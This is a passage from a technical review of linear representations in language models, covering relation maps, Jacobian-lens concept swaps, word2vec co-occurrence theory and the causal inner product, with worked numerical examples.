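They then measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map gives the same first token as the full model. It averaged 59% across 47 relations. When they set W to zero, which gives every subject the same answer, the average was 17%. The constant-offset version did worse than the full map in every group of relations. But this is a stricter test of offsets than the word2vec test, because it requires one vector to lead from a subject in a middle layer to its object in the last layer. Offsets within a single layer could be parallel even if no vector does this.

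Hernandez and colleagues ran the maps backwards to test whether they capture something the model uses. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". They calculated how the hidden state for Miles Davis would have to change for the map to give "guitar". When they made that change, the model continued with "guitar". They counted an edit as a success if the new object became the model's top prediction. The ranges below cover different wordings of the prompt.

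| Relation | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Country to capital | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Athlete to sport | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

Just under half of the relations had a faithfulness above 60%. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method reached 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies. The maps also work only in some layers. For athletes and sports, faithfulness was high from layers 7 to 17 and then fell sharply, possibly because the later layers replace information about the current word with information about the next one.

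*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) appears to contradict the findings on static embeddings, where offsets were most regular for inflections. It reports that for word forms, multiplying the subject state by the mean Jacobian works nearly as well without the constant b as with it, and concludes that models encode these relations by multiplication instead of addition. But this result doesn't rule out a constant offset, because multiplying by a matrix can have the same effect as adding a vector. If every subject state s has a dot product of 1 with some vector u, then the matrix I + vuᵀ turns each s into s + v.

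### Why some relations fit and others don't

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, argue that how well a linear map fits a relation depends more on how the model represents the subject than on the relation itself. In OLMo-3-7B (2025) they found the same contrast between relations, with a faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They then built a readout that contains no information about the relation. It uses average Jacobians from the neutral prompt "… is known for" and ranks every token by how strongly the subject's hidden state evokes it. The higher this readout ranked the model's answers for a relation, the better the linear map fitted that relation, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. How often the subject and object occur together in the training documents had a weaker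 correlation with the fit, at 0.46.

On this account, a country's capital is already available in its hidden state before any question is asked, whereas the name of a person's father seldom is. The account works less well for relations with few possible answers. People are not chiefly known for their gender, but a relation map from names to genders still fits well because there are only two options.

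Rohweder and colleagues also tested the parts of relation maps separately, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete map for capitals gave 12 correct answers. It still gave 12 when they kept its constant b but took the term Ws from the map for largest cities, and none when they used the constant alone. In the reverse exchange, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. The matrices for the two relations thus have much the same effect, and the constant largely determines whether the map gives the capital or the largest city. This is closer to a word offset than the general formula suggests, because after a similar linear transformation of the country, switching from largest city to capital amounts to adding a vector. But even the complete maps missed almost half of the answers, while the model itself answered both questions correctly for all 22 countries.

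Faithfulness can overstate how much a map captures, since it counts only the first token. When the model was asked which university a person attended, its answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that without identifying any particular university. Faithfulness can also understate how much is linear. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained linear probes on subject states from five models and found readable signals in every category they tried, including facts for which Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear encoding. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for facts about companies, on a measure that equals 1 when the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 when it always ranks second. The low faithfulness score for chief executives shows only that an average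 of eight Jacobians fails, and another linear formula might succeed. However, a trained probe may read information that the model doesn't use in that form.

### Concept hierarchies

Facts such as "Japan is in Eastern Asia" and "Eastern Asia is in Asia" involve the same relation at different levels. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) asked whether one linear structure covers all levels. They computed a separate relation map for each level of five hierarchies (places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics) in four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They inverted each map to get one direction for every parent concept, such as "part of Asia", then assigned each child to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's hidden state.

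In Llama 3.1 8B, the inverted maps picked the right parent in 52% of cases for research topics and 93% for organisations. Editing the hidden states, for example by subtracting "part of France" from Paris and adding "part of Germany", made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the hierarchy. A simpler direction, the average hidden state of a parent's children, did worse. In the hierarchy of people, it identified 47% of the parents, compared with 89% for the inverted maps, and 10% of its edits worked, compared with 65%.

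The scores were highest with the inverted maps restricted to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of a few thousand. Each parent has one direction, and one level of a hierarchy can contain more than 200 parents, so this result doesn't mean that a single concept occupies 200 dimensions.

Maps from one hierarchy often identified parents in another, but edits with them mostly failed. The subspaces that the maps read from also overlapped less between hierarchies than within one. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the model places each hierarchy in its own subspace, although the arrangement inside those subspaces is similar. If so, no single "is a kind of" offset works for both dolphins and footballers. In Qwen3 14B, too, the directions for organisms identified the right parent in 80% of cases, but only 12% of the edits worked.

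### Exchanging one concept for another

Relation maps need a new matrix for every relation. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that instead gives each word one vector per layer and uses it for any question. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. As with relation maps, the starting point is how a small change in a hidden state affects the final one. But they average this effect over 1,000 varied prompts and over the current and all later positions in each text:

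J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying the unembedding by J gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The vector for "spider" shows which change to a hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to write "spider" now or later.

To exchange "spider" for "ant", they first calculate how much of each vector the hidden state h contains, taking into account that the two may overlap. Call these amounts c₁ for "spider" and c₂ for "ant". Swapping the amounts and leaving the rest of the state alone gives

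h′ = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v_ant − v_spider)

The swap therefore adds a multiple of the offset between two word vectors, much like the 2013 arithmetic. The researchers then let the model continue its computation from the changed state and observe its answer, rather than looking for the nearest word as in 2013.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8" without writing "spider". After the swap, it answered "6". On 50 prompts with such an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all models from 2025. The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer,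 by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up the number of legs.

A stricter test is whether the same exchange works for different questions. For example, the same swap of France for China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53%). Countries worked best and number words worst. These results are evidence for reusable concept vectors, because in each trial the model had to carry out the rest of the computation on the changed state. But the success rates are well below what we would expect if the model always stored these concepts along these exact directions. Some failures may come from concepts that no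 single token matches, since the lens has vectors only for single tokens.

The lens vectors cover little of what the model represents about a concept. Gurnee and colleagues built ordinary concept vectors by taking the hidden state after "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated each vector with a combination of 16 lens vectors, which accounted for a median of 6–7% of its variance. Then they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they tried to change its choice. With all changes scaled to the same size, the approximation brought the new word into the top five answers in 59% of trials, the remainder of the concept vector in 5%, and the pure lens vectors in 88%.

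The method itself produces part of that contrast, because it selects directions for their effect on what the model writes. Comparing the two parts on unspoken intermediate steps is more informative, since the model doesn't write those words. There the lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance and changed the answer in 61% of trials, while the remainder changed it in 28%. When the researchers kept the lens amounts at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. Most of an averaged concept vector therefore contributes little to these answers, even though it may encode the concept accurately.

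The vector for a concept may affect some tasks but not others. In one experiment, researchers gave a language model a passage in Spanish and swapped its vectors for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages, so the model must also represent the language of a text in some way that the swap doesn't change.

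## Do word offsets and transformer directions have a common cause?

Word2vec offsets and transformer directions may resemble each other because the same process produces both. The main candidate is learning from co-occurrence, which is how often words appear near each other in text. Both kinds of network do this, and a fairly simple argument explains why it should lead to constant offsets. The argument works well for static embeddings and for the last hidden state of a transformer, but it explains much less about the layers in between.

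### Word vectors as a compressed table of co-occurrences

Let P(i) be the probability that a randomly chosen word in a text is i, and P(i,j) the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words is i and j. The ratio

M(i,j) = P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j))

is 1 if the two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 3 if they do so three times as often. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI.

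Word2vec never computes this table, but in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg showed that it approximates one. They analysed the most popular version of skip-gram, which gives each word one vector w for its use as the central word and another, c, for its use as a neighbour. During training, the network sees real pairs of neighbouring words mixed with k times as many fake pairs, whose second word is random, and has to tell them apart. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1 / (1 + exp(−w · c)). The best estimate sets the odds to the number of real occurrences divided by the number of fake ones, which gives

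w · c = log [P(w,c) / (k P(w) P(c))] = PMI(w,c) − log k

For example, a pair that occurs 60 times in the text and 20 times among the fakes should get a dot product of log 3, or about 1.1.

This result assumes that training can set every dot product independently. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), the proof requires vectors with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words. Real word vectors are far shorter. With k = 1, Levy and Goldberg's trained vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 29% at 500 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000. Short vectors can't match every target dot product, and the objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more than on rare ones.

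Fournier and Dunbar tested how close the approximation is in practice. They trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, with settings chosen to match the theory as closely as possible, and used a linear formula to predict each word's vector from its row in the PMI table. The correlation between predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.64 over the ten thousand most common words, and reached 0.83 for "king". The PMI table therefore explains much, but not all, of word2vec's geometry.

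### Why equal ratios give equal offsets

Several theories of the offsets start from ratios of probabilities. Take any context word χ, such as "crown" or "walked". The theories suppose that

P(χ | king) / P(χ | queen) ≈ P(χ | man) / P(χ | woman)

In other words, changing a word from female to male changes how often χ appears nearby by the same factor, whether or not the word is royal. If we take logarithms, the ratios become differences, and the PMI rows of "king" and "queen" differ by exactly as much as those of "man" and "woman". Vectors that reproduce the PMI table then satisfy

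(king − queen) · c = (man − woman) · c

for the vector c of every context word. If the context vectors cover all directions of the space, the two offsets must be identical.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) derived the king and queen analogy from this kind of condition. Their account also requires the four words to lie in one plane, which Fournier and Dunbar consider unlikely because real offsets are far from parallel. The equal ratios are also an assumption, which is a more basic difficulty. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) ask how accurate the approximation is, how many dimensions the argument needs, and whether some analogies should appear before others.

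Arora and colleagues (2016) offered a deeper explanation. They modeled writing as a random walk through a space of meanings, where each step produces words from nearby. If the words are spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two word vectors matches their PMI, and small departures from equal ratios do little harm. But an even spread would make all dimensions equally important, and Korchinski and colleagues found that some matter far more than others in Wikipedia. They also object that such a space gives no reason to expect equal ratios.

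Allen and Hospedales (2019) avoided assumptions about how people produce text. They argued that the analogy works when the pair "king" and "woman" is a paraphrase of the pair "man" and "queen", meaning that the words around "king" and "woman" when they occur together have the same distribution as the words around "man" and "queen" when they occur together. They expressed the PMI row of "queen" as the sum the analogy predicts plus several error terms, one of which measures how far the two pairs are from being paraphrases.

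Fournier and Dunbar tested this account on their Wikipedia text. Only 16% of the word pairs that the theory needs for the BATS analogies ever appeared together within the five-word window, yet vectors trained on the same text did about as well as expected on the analogies. For each pair that did appear, they ranked all 100 million possible pairs by how well they paraphrased it, and the supposed paraphrase typically ranked millions of places down. Estimates from such rare events are noisy, and they had to replace many zero probabilities with a tiny constant. Even so, word2vec's offsets seem unlikely to come from joint occurrences that were mostly missing from its training text.

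### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues explain where the equal ratios might come from. They treat a word as a list of attributes, such as royal or not, female or male, and noun or adjective. This idea comes from psychology experiments in which people describe words by their features. They assume that each attribute affects the word's surroundings independently of the others, so the ratio M(i,j) is a product with one factor per attribute. When both values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s if the two words share the value and 1 − s if they don't, where s, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the attribute affects the surrounding text.

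The invented example below uses two attributes, royalty with s = 0.5 and gender with s = 0.2. "King" and "queen" share royalty but not gender, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. "King" and "woman" share neither, so their ratio is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

| Row | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| queen | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| man | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
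| woman | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| queen − king | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| woman − man | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| log queen − log king | −0.41 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| log woman − log man | −0.41 | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.41 |

If we use the rows of raw ratios as word vectors, the two gender offsets differ, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If we take logarithms first, the offsets are the same. The royalty factor multiplies the ratios for both "queen" and "king", and the logarithm turns it into an added term, which cancels when we subtract one word's vector from the other's.

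Word vectors are much shorter than these rows, so compression must also preserve the offsets. Korchinski and colleagues compress the table using its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and the table is a weighted sum of the patterns these numbers form, with weights called eigenvalues. To get word vectors with K entries, they keep the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

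In the example, write r = 1 for royal words and −1 for common ones, and g = 1 for female words and −1 for male ones. Apart from a constant that is the same for every pair, the logarithm of the table is

log M(i,j) = 0.55 rᵢrⱼ + 0.20 gᵢgⱼ

so it has one pattern for royalty and one for gender. Two numbers per word are then enough to reproduce it:

- king: (0.74, −0.45)
- queen: (0.74, 0.45)
- man: (−0.74, −0.45)
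- woman: (−0.74, 0.45)

Both steps from male to female are (0, 0.90).

The raw table also contains the product of r and g. This pattern gives "queen" and "man" one value and "king" and "woman" the opposite value, so it makes the two gender offsets differ. Its strength is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, less than that of either attribute, and dropping it restores the parallelogram. But if there were a third attribute of strength 0.05, the product would be stronger than that attribute, and any K large enough to include all three attributes would also include the product. A vocabulary with many attributes has a great many such products. The logarithm of the table contains none, so with d attributes the model gives exact offsets however strong or weak the attributes are.

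This accounts for several earlier observations. The top eigenvectors of real co-occurrence tables separate words by meaning. Analogies improve as one adds dimensions, because each new dimension can bring in another attribute, and they also improve when one uses logarithms. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed the benefit of logarithms with a vocabulary of 10,000 words from Wikipedia and the word2vec questions. The logarithm was always more accurate than the raw ratio, and its accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

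The model also explains why removing the example pairs has so little effect on analogies. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues deleted the sentences in which pairs such as "king" and "queen" occur together, and the analogies still worked. Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for such pairs to zero in their Wikipedia table, and accuracy barely fell. In their model, gender affects how a word co-occurs with every other word, so one missing entry per word hardly changes the pattern. Random noise and gaps in the vocabulary have little effect for the same reason. In one simulation with twelve attributes, the analogies still worked after they added noise and kept only 15% of the possible words, which removed over 97% of the table.

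Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model is greatly simplified. Words like "bank" have several meanings, and some attributes depend on others, as when a category has subcategories. They also derive parallel offsets from the model, but their comparison with Wikipedia measures analogy accuracy, which can be high even when offsets aren't parallel. Word2vec offsets are only weakly parallel. Noise could explain this, but so could attributes that don't act independently.

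The model helps explain why some relations have more regular offsets than others. Making a noun plural changes one attribute in much the same way for every noun. Synonyms don't differ in any particular attribute, so the model gives no reason to expect a constant offset between them. Capitals would have regular offsets if being a capital affected the words around a city's name in the same way in every country, but the weak pairing scores for facts about the world suggest that such effects often vary.

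### From neighbouring words to the next token

A transformer predicts the next token from everything that precedes it, rather than building a table of word pairs. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that a version of the logarithm argument still applies. They assume that a few yes-or-no concepts determine the next token, and that the context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

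Write h(x) for the last hidden state after a context x, and u(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y. Since token probabilities are proportional to exp(h(x) · u(y)), their ratio satisfies

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = h(x) · (u(queen) − u(king))

Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" against "king" are the same as the odds of "woman" against "man". Then the offsets from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" have the same dot product with the hidden state of every such context, so any difference between the offsets is orthogonal to all of these hidden states. This is the equal-ratio argument from word2vec, applied to whole contexts instead of single context words.

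The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but it can easily fail in real text. For example, a chess manual uses "king" and "queen" in proportions that have little to do with gender. The argument also doesn't cover contexts that determine the gender, such as a sentence that has already called the ruler "she". In the simplified model, the probability of "king" after that sentence is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity.

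Jiang and colleagues handle those contexts by looking at how training proceeds. A model of this kind can't output a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing it closer. Let h₁ be the hidden state of a context that says only "female", h₀ that of a context that says only "male", and Δ the offset from the male to the female word of some pair. Jiang and colleagues study a simplified version of the training problem with the loss

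exp(−Δ · h₁) + exp(Δ · h₀)

summed over all pairs. Every pair faces the same two hidden states. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent, the standard method of training by small downhill steps, leads in such a problem to the direction that separates the two sides by the widest margin. There is only one such direction. All the offsets therefore turn towards it, whatever the other attributes of their words.

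In a second theorem, the hidden states change as well. If all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the concept direction h₁ − h₀ in the last hidden state also ends up parallel to the word offsets in the unembedding. This is the closest theoretical link between word offsets and concept directions in transformers.

Simulations agreed with the theory even where its assumptions failed. Jiang and colleagues generated random networks of three to seven related concepts and trained vectors to predict missing concepts. Offsets for the same concept had average cosine similarities of about 0.97 or higher among the context vectors, among the output vectors, and between the two sets. Offsets for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. However, the model in these simulations had no attention or layers, just a pair of lookup tables with one freely adjustable vector for each context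 and each output.

Jiang and colleagues took matching passages from books in two languages and averaged the differences between their hidden states in LLaMA-2-7B (2023). They compared this average difference with the average word offsets for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish passage difference was more similar to the French–Spanish word offset than to any other. The similarities were much lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the complexity of language and partly to concepts that need more than one dimension.

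The theory covers only the last hidden state because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its formula for the odds applies only immediately before the unembedding. The theory treats everything the transformer does before that point as a function h that can place a context wherever the training objective requires.

### An explanation from architecture

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) propose a cause that would also apply to the earlier layers. Whatever an attention head copies has to pass through the head's matrices, so they argue that it must lie in the same subspace in every context for the head to pick it up reliably. On this account, linear structure comes from how a transformer moves information rather than from the statistics of text.

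To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, with a small non-linear network in place of the linear unembedding. The model answered about 95% of new problems correctly, but in some runs a linear probe on the same hidden states got only about 20% right. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a regular pattern, and the probe succeeded. So if nothing forces a transformer to store the answer linearly, it can solve a task without doing so.

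Saurez and colleagues present this as evidence against an explanation from training alone, but it doesn't contradict the theorems of Jiang and colleagues, because those also assume that the output is a dot product. Saurez and colleagues' own theorem applies only to features that a linear map can read, and it can't show that a given feature is one of them. Information used only by the feed-forward parts of each layer could take a form that a linear map can't read, because those parts are non-linear, much like the replacement output in the experiment. If the architectural explanation is right, it also weakens the case from word2vec, because word2vec has no attention.

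### Co-occurrence inside real transformers

More direct evidence comes from comparing co-occurrence counts with the hidden states of trained models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) predicts certain arrangements, including circles, from regularities in word co-occurrence and finds them in both word embeddings and deep transformers. As with the analogies, the arrangements survive large changes to the counts because many words contribute to them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) makes a similar case for hierarchies of nouns, using Wikipedia co-occurrence counts within a sixteen-word window.

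Such theories describe a fixed arrangement of vectors, but a transformer changes its vectors at every layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) addresses this by studying the average effect of attention over a large body of text. That average correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which could explain how word statistics shape hidden states in layers far from the input. However, the average leaves out what the model does with a particular sentence.

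Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether co-occurrence predicts which relations are linear. They fitted relation maps and measured how often edits based on them made the model answer with a different object. They used GPT-J (2021) and two versions of OLMo (2024), a model family whose training text is public. For OLMo, they counted how often each subject and object appeared together in a training sequence, across about two trillion tokens, and repeated the measurements at several stages of training.

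The success of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object occurred together. For the frequency of the subject alone the correlation was 0.66, and for the object alone 0.59. Above a certain average number of co-occurrences, more than 90% of the edits succeeded:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
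| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

Relations that passed the threshold were very likely to have a good map even after only 41 billion tokens of training. The smaller OLMo needed more than twice as many examples as the larger one, though three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

Models also know frequent facts best, so a good linear map might reflect how well the model knows the facts rather than how often they occur. But OLMo-7B had learned which constellations stars belong to without forming a consistent linear map for that relation. Given five examples, it named the correct constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. Stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average. Only one other relation out of 24, between products and the companies that make them, showed a similar gap, so for most relations knowledge and linearity increase together.

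How well the maps fit gives some information about the training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo to estimate how often a word occurs in the training data, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only how confidently and accurately the model recalled the fact. For the joint frequency of subject and object, which the theory is about, predictions using the maps were not clearly better than simple baselines.

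Later evidence for the role of co-occurrence is weaker. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2025) found that in OLMo-3-7B, how readily the subject's hidden state evokes the answer predicted the fit of relation maps better than co-occurrence did. They measured fit by faithfulness, not by edits, so the results aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones. Still, frequency may matter mostly because it determines which facts a model strongly associates with a subject.

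The frequency result also fits the theory of offsets imperfectly. PMI divides out the overall frequency of words, so a rare pair can have a higher PMI than a common one. The theory doesn't depend on the two words of a pair occurring together either, since deleting the co-occurrences of "king" and "queen" left the analogies almost intact. In the transformers, by contrast, the frequency with which the two words occurred together best predicted a good map. The two results may be compatible because a model that has seen a word more often can estimate all its ratios more precisely, and frequent pairs tend to consist of frequent words. But a map from Athens to Greece may also need a stored fact about Athens in particular, which an offset doesn't need, and the sentences that mention both places would matter most for learning that fact.

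Fitting relation maps before and after editing the training documents in which a subject and its object occur together could show whether co-occurrence causes the linear structure or only accompanies it. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to go back to an earlier stage of a model's training, make such an edit, and repeat the training from there. The paper used this method to study whether models learn facts. Its results support a link with co-occurrence, but co-occurrence and the other standard ways of finding relevant documents didn't fully account for which questions a model could answer.

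Co-occurrence may also matter less as training goes on. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examines how models trained on speech to children link words to tokens that describe the child's surroundings. At first, the strength of each link followed how often the word and token occurred together. Later improvements did not follow co-occurrence, which suggests that the models had begun to rely on richer features of the text.

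### Where a shared cause would predict directions

If the logarithm argument is right for both kinds of network, we should expect a direction for any contrast that changes the odds of many word pairs by a similar factor and is common enough for the model to learn that factor. Singular versus plural, male versus female, and English versus French are good candidates. We can be most confident in this prediction for the unembedding and the last hidden state, where the formula for the odds holds exactly.

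A model might represent an abstract trait such as honesty as a direction, but neither the co-occurrence of words nor the log-odds theorem gives a reason to expect it. No pairs of tokens differ only in honesty, and an honest answer can begin with the same word as a dishonest one. The difference lies in whole passages, and how much it changes the odds of a particular word depends on the question.

In the middle layers, a hidden state affects the odds only through all the layers that follow. Those layers are partly non-linear, so adding the same vector in two contexts can change the odds by different amounts. The residual stream reduces this problem somewhat, because a vector that a middle layer adds to it reaches the unembedding unless a later layer cancels it. This somewhat favors storing information early in the form needed at the end, but only information about the words the model is about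 to write. Much of what the middle layers compute is intermediate, such as the unspoken "spider" that Claude uses to work out a number of legs. The swap experiments are good evidence that such intermediate concepts can have directions, but we wouldn't have predicted those directions from the statistics that word2vec and transformers share.

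## What does the causal inner product establish?

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, also start from the formula for word odds at the last hidden state. They assume linear structure exists and work out what follows, without asking why training produces it. Their theorems connect parallel word offsets, linear probes and steering vectors. They also propose the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which all three can share one direction.

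### From word offsets to reading and steering

Park and colleagues treat a concept as something about the next word that can change on its own, such as its gender or its language. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable, because the next word could be "king", "queen", "roi" or "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't become French and Russian at the same time.

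They begin with offsets between unembedding vectors. A concept is linear there if the offset of every counterfactual pair is a positive multiple of one direction r. This demands less than the 2013 claim, since the offsets have to be parallel but can differ in length. Now suppose that the next word is either "king" or "queen". The log odds are the dot product of the last hidden state h with the offset between the two words, so

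log [P(queen) / P(king)] = α h · r

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The same r works for "man" and "woman" with a different α, so r acts as a linear probe for gender. The proof takes one line of algebra, and its substance lies in the assumption that all pairs share a direction. Unlike a trained probe, r doesn't absorb accidental correlations in a dataset. If the French texts in the dataset were mostly about men, a trained probe for gender might partly detect French.

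A direction for steering comes from hidden states instead. The contexts "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," should give different odds for gender and the same odds for every concept separable from it. Suppose the hidden states of all such pairs of contexts differ by positive multiples of one direction s. Then

s_gender · r_gender > 0 and s_gender · r_language = 0

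Adding s_gender to a hidden state therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king".

Each concept thus has a direction r for reading it and a direction s for changing it, and the two can differ. In an invented example, "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1), so the gender offset is (2, 0) and the language offset is (1, 1). Adding the gender offset to a hidden state raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 4 and those of "roi" against "king" by 2, so the output shifts toward French words as well as female ones. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 2 and leaves those of "roi" against "king" unchanged.

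### Why ordinary angles are arbitrary

The 45-degree angle between the two offsets in the example doesn't show that the model treats gender and language as related, because we can change the angle without changing the model's predictions. If we replace every word vector u with Au, where A is any invertible matrix, and every hidden state h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh, the matrices cancel in the dot product and each word keeps its score. The table uses the matrix that turns (x, y) into (x − y, 2y), which changes the hidden state (1, 2) into (1, 1.5).

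| Word | Old vector | Score with h = (1, 2) | New vector | Score with h = (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 3 | (0, 2) | 3 |
| reine | (3, 1) | 5 | (2, 2) | 5 |

The scores are the same, but the gender and language offsets are now perpendicular. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value in both sets of coordinates.

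The choice of A doesn't affect the strict claim that a relation has one constant offset, because exactly parallel offsets stay parallel under any A. But it does change the cosine between offsets that are only approximately parallel. Word2vec's vectors can be transformed in the same way without changing its training objective, which depends only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors. The average cosine of about 0.3 between its offsets for inflections therefore depends partly on which coordinates training happened to produce.

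### Choosing an inner product

An inner product is a generalised dot product, ⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀMw, where the matrix M determines how long vectors are and which ones are perpendicular. A causal inner product makes the reading directions r of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues prove that M then turns each concept's reading direction into its steering direction, s = Mr. This is useful because pairs of words are easy to collect, whereas prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to write.

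To find M, they assume that separable concepts are independent across the vocabulary. If we draw a token at random from the list of all tokens, learning that it is French should say almost nothing about its gender. They also assume that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, which would mean 4,096 for LLaMA-2-7B. Even these strong assumptions leave one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for fixing those numbers, so they take the simplest choice:

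M = Cov(u)⁻¹

The causal inner product uses the inverse of the unembedding vectors' covariance matrix. The covariance matrix records how much the vectors' entries vary and how far they vary together. The inner product therefore gives less weight to differences in directions where the vectors are widely spread. Using it is equivalent to whitening the vectors, or transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction.

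For the four words in the example, the covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the gender offset (2, 0) by this inverse gives (2, −2), the same direction as the (1, −1) that changed gender without changing language. The dot product of (2, −2) with the language offset is zero, so the angle between the two offsets is 90 degrees under the causal inner product instead of 45. The angle is exactly 90 degrees because the four words contain each combination of gender and language once. If we leave "reine" out of the vocabulary, the same calculation gives 60 degrees, although the offsets haven't changed.

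### What held in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B (2023) with 641 word pairs for 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, comparatives, male and female, country and capital, capitalisation, and translations between four languages. For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the other pairs in the same concept and measured how far the pair's own offset pointed in that direction. For 26 concepts, the offsets aligned with the average much more closely than those of 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

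Random pairs are a weak baseline, because offsets from one group of words to another would beat it even if the pairs were shuffled, for example by matching countries with the wrong capitals. The LLaMA-2 test therefore supports a common direction from countries to capitals, but it doesn't establish that each country is regularly paired with its own capital.

Most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to each other under the causal inner product. The exceptions were mostly between plausibly related concepts, such as different verb forms, or capitalisation and translation into or out of German, which capitalises all nouns. Shared words may explain some of these exceptions, though. "Accept" appears in the pairs for "accepts", "accepted" and "acceptable", and two offsets that start from the same word have a cosine of 0.5 even if the three words have mutually perpendicular vectors of equal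 length.

Ordinary cosine also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, which Park and colleagues attribute to initialisation or some implicit effect of training. The causal inner product did better in some cases. The direction from common to rare words had a high ordinary cosine with many unrelated concepts, which the causal inner product reduced. English-to-French and French-to-German appeared unrelated under ordinary cosine but related under the causal inner product. In Gemma-2B (2024), the causal inner product still reflected the meanings of the concepts, but ordinary cosine did not.

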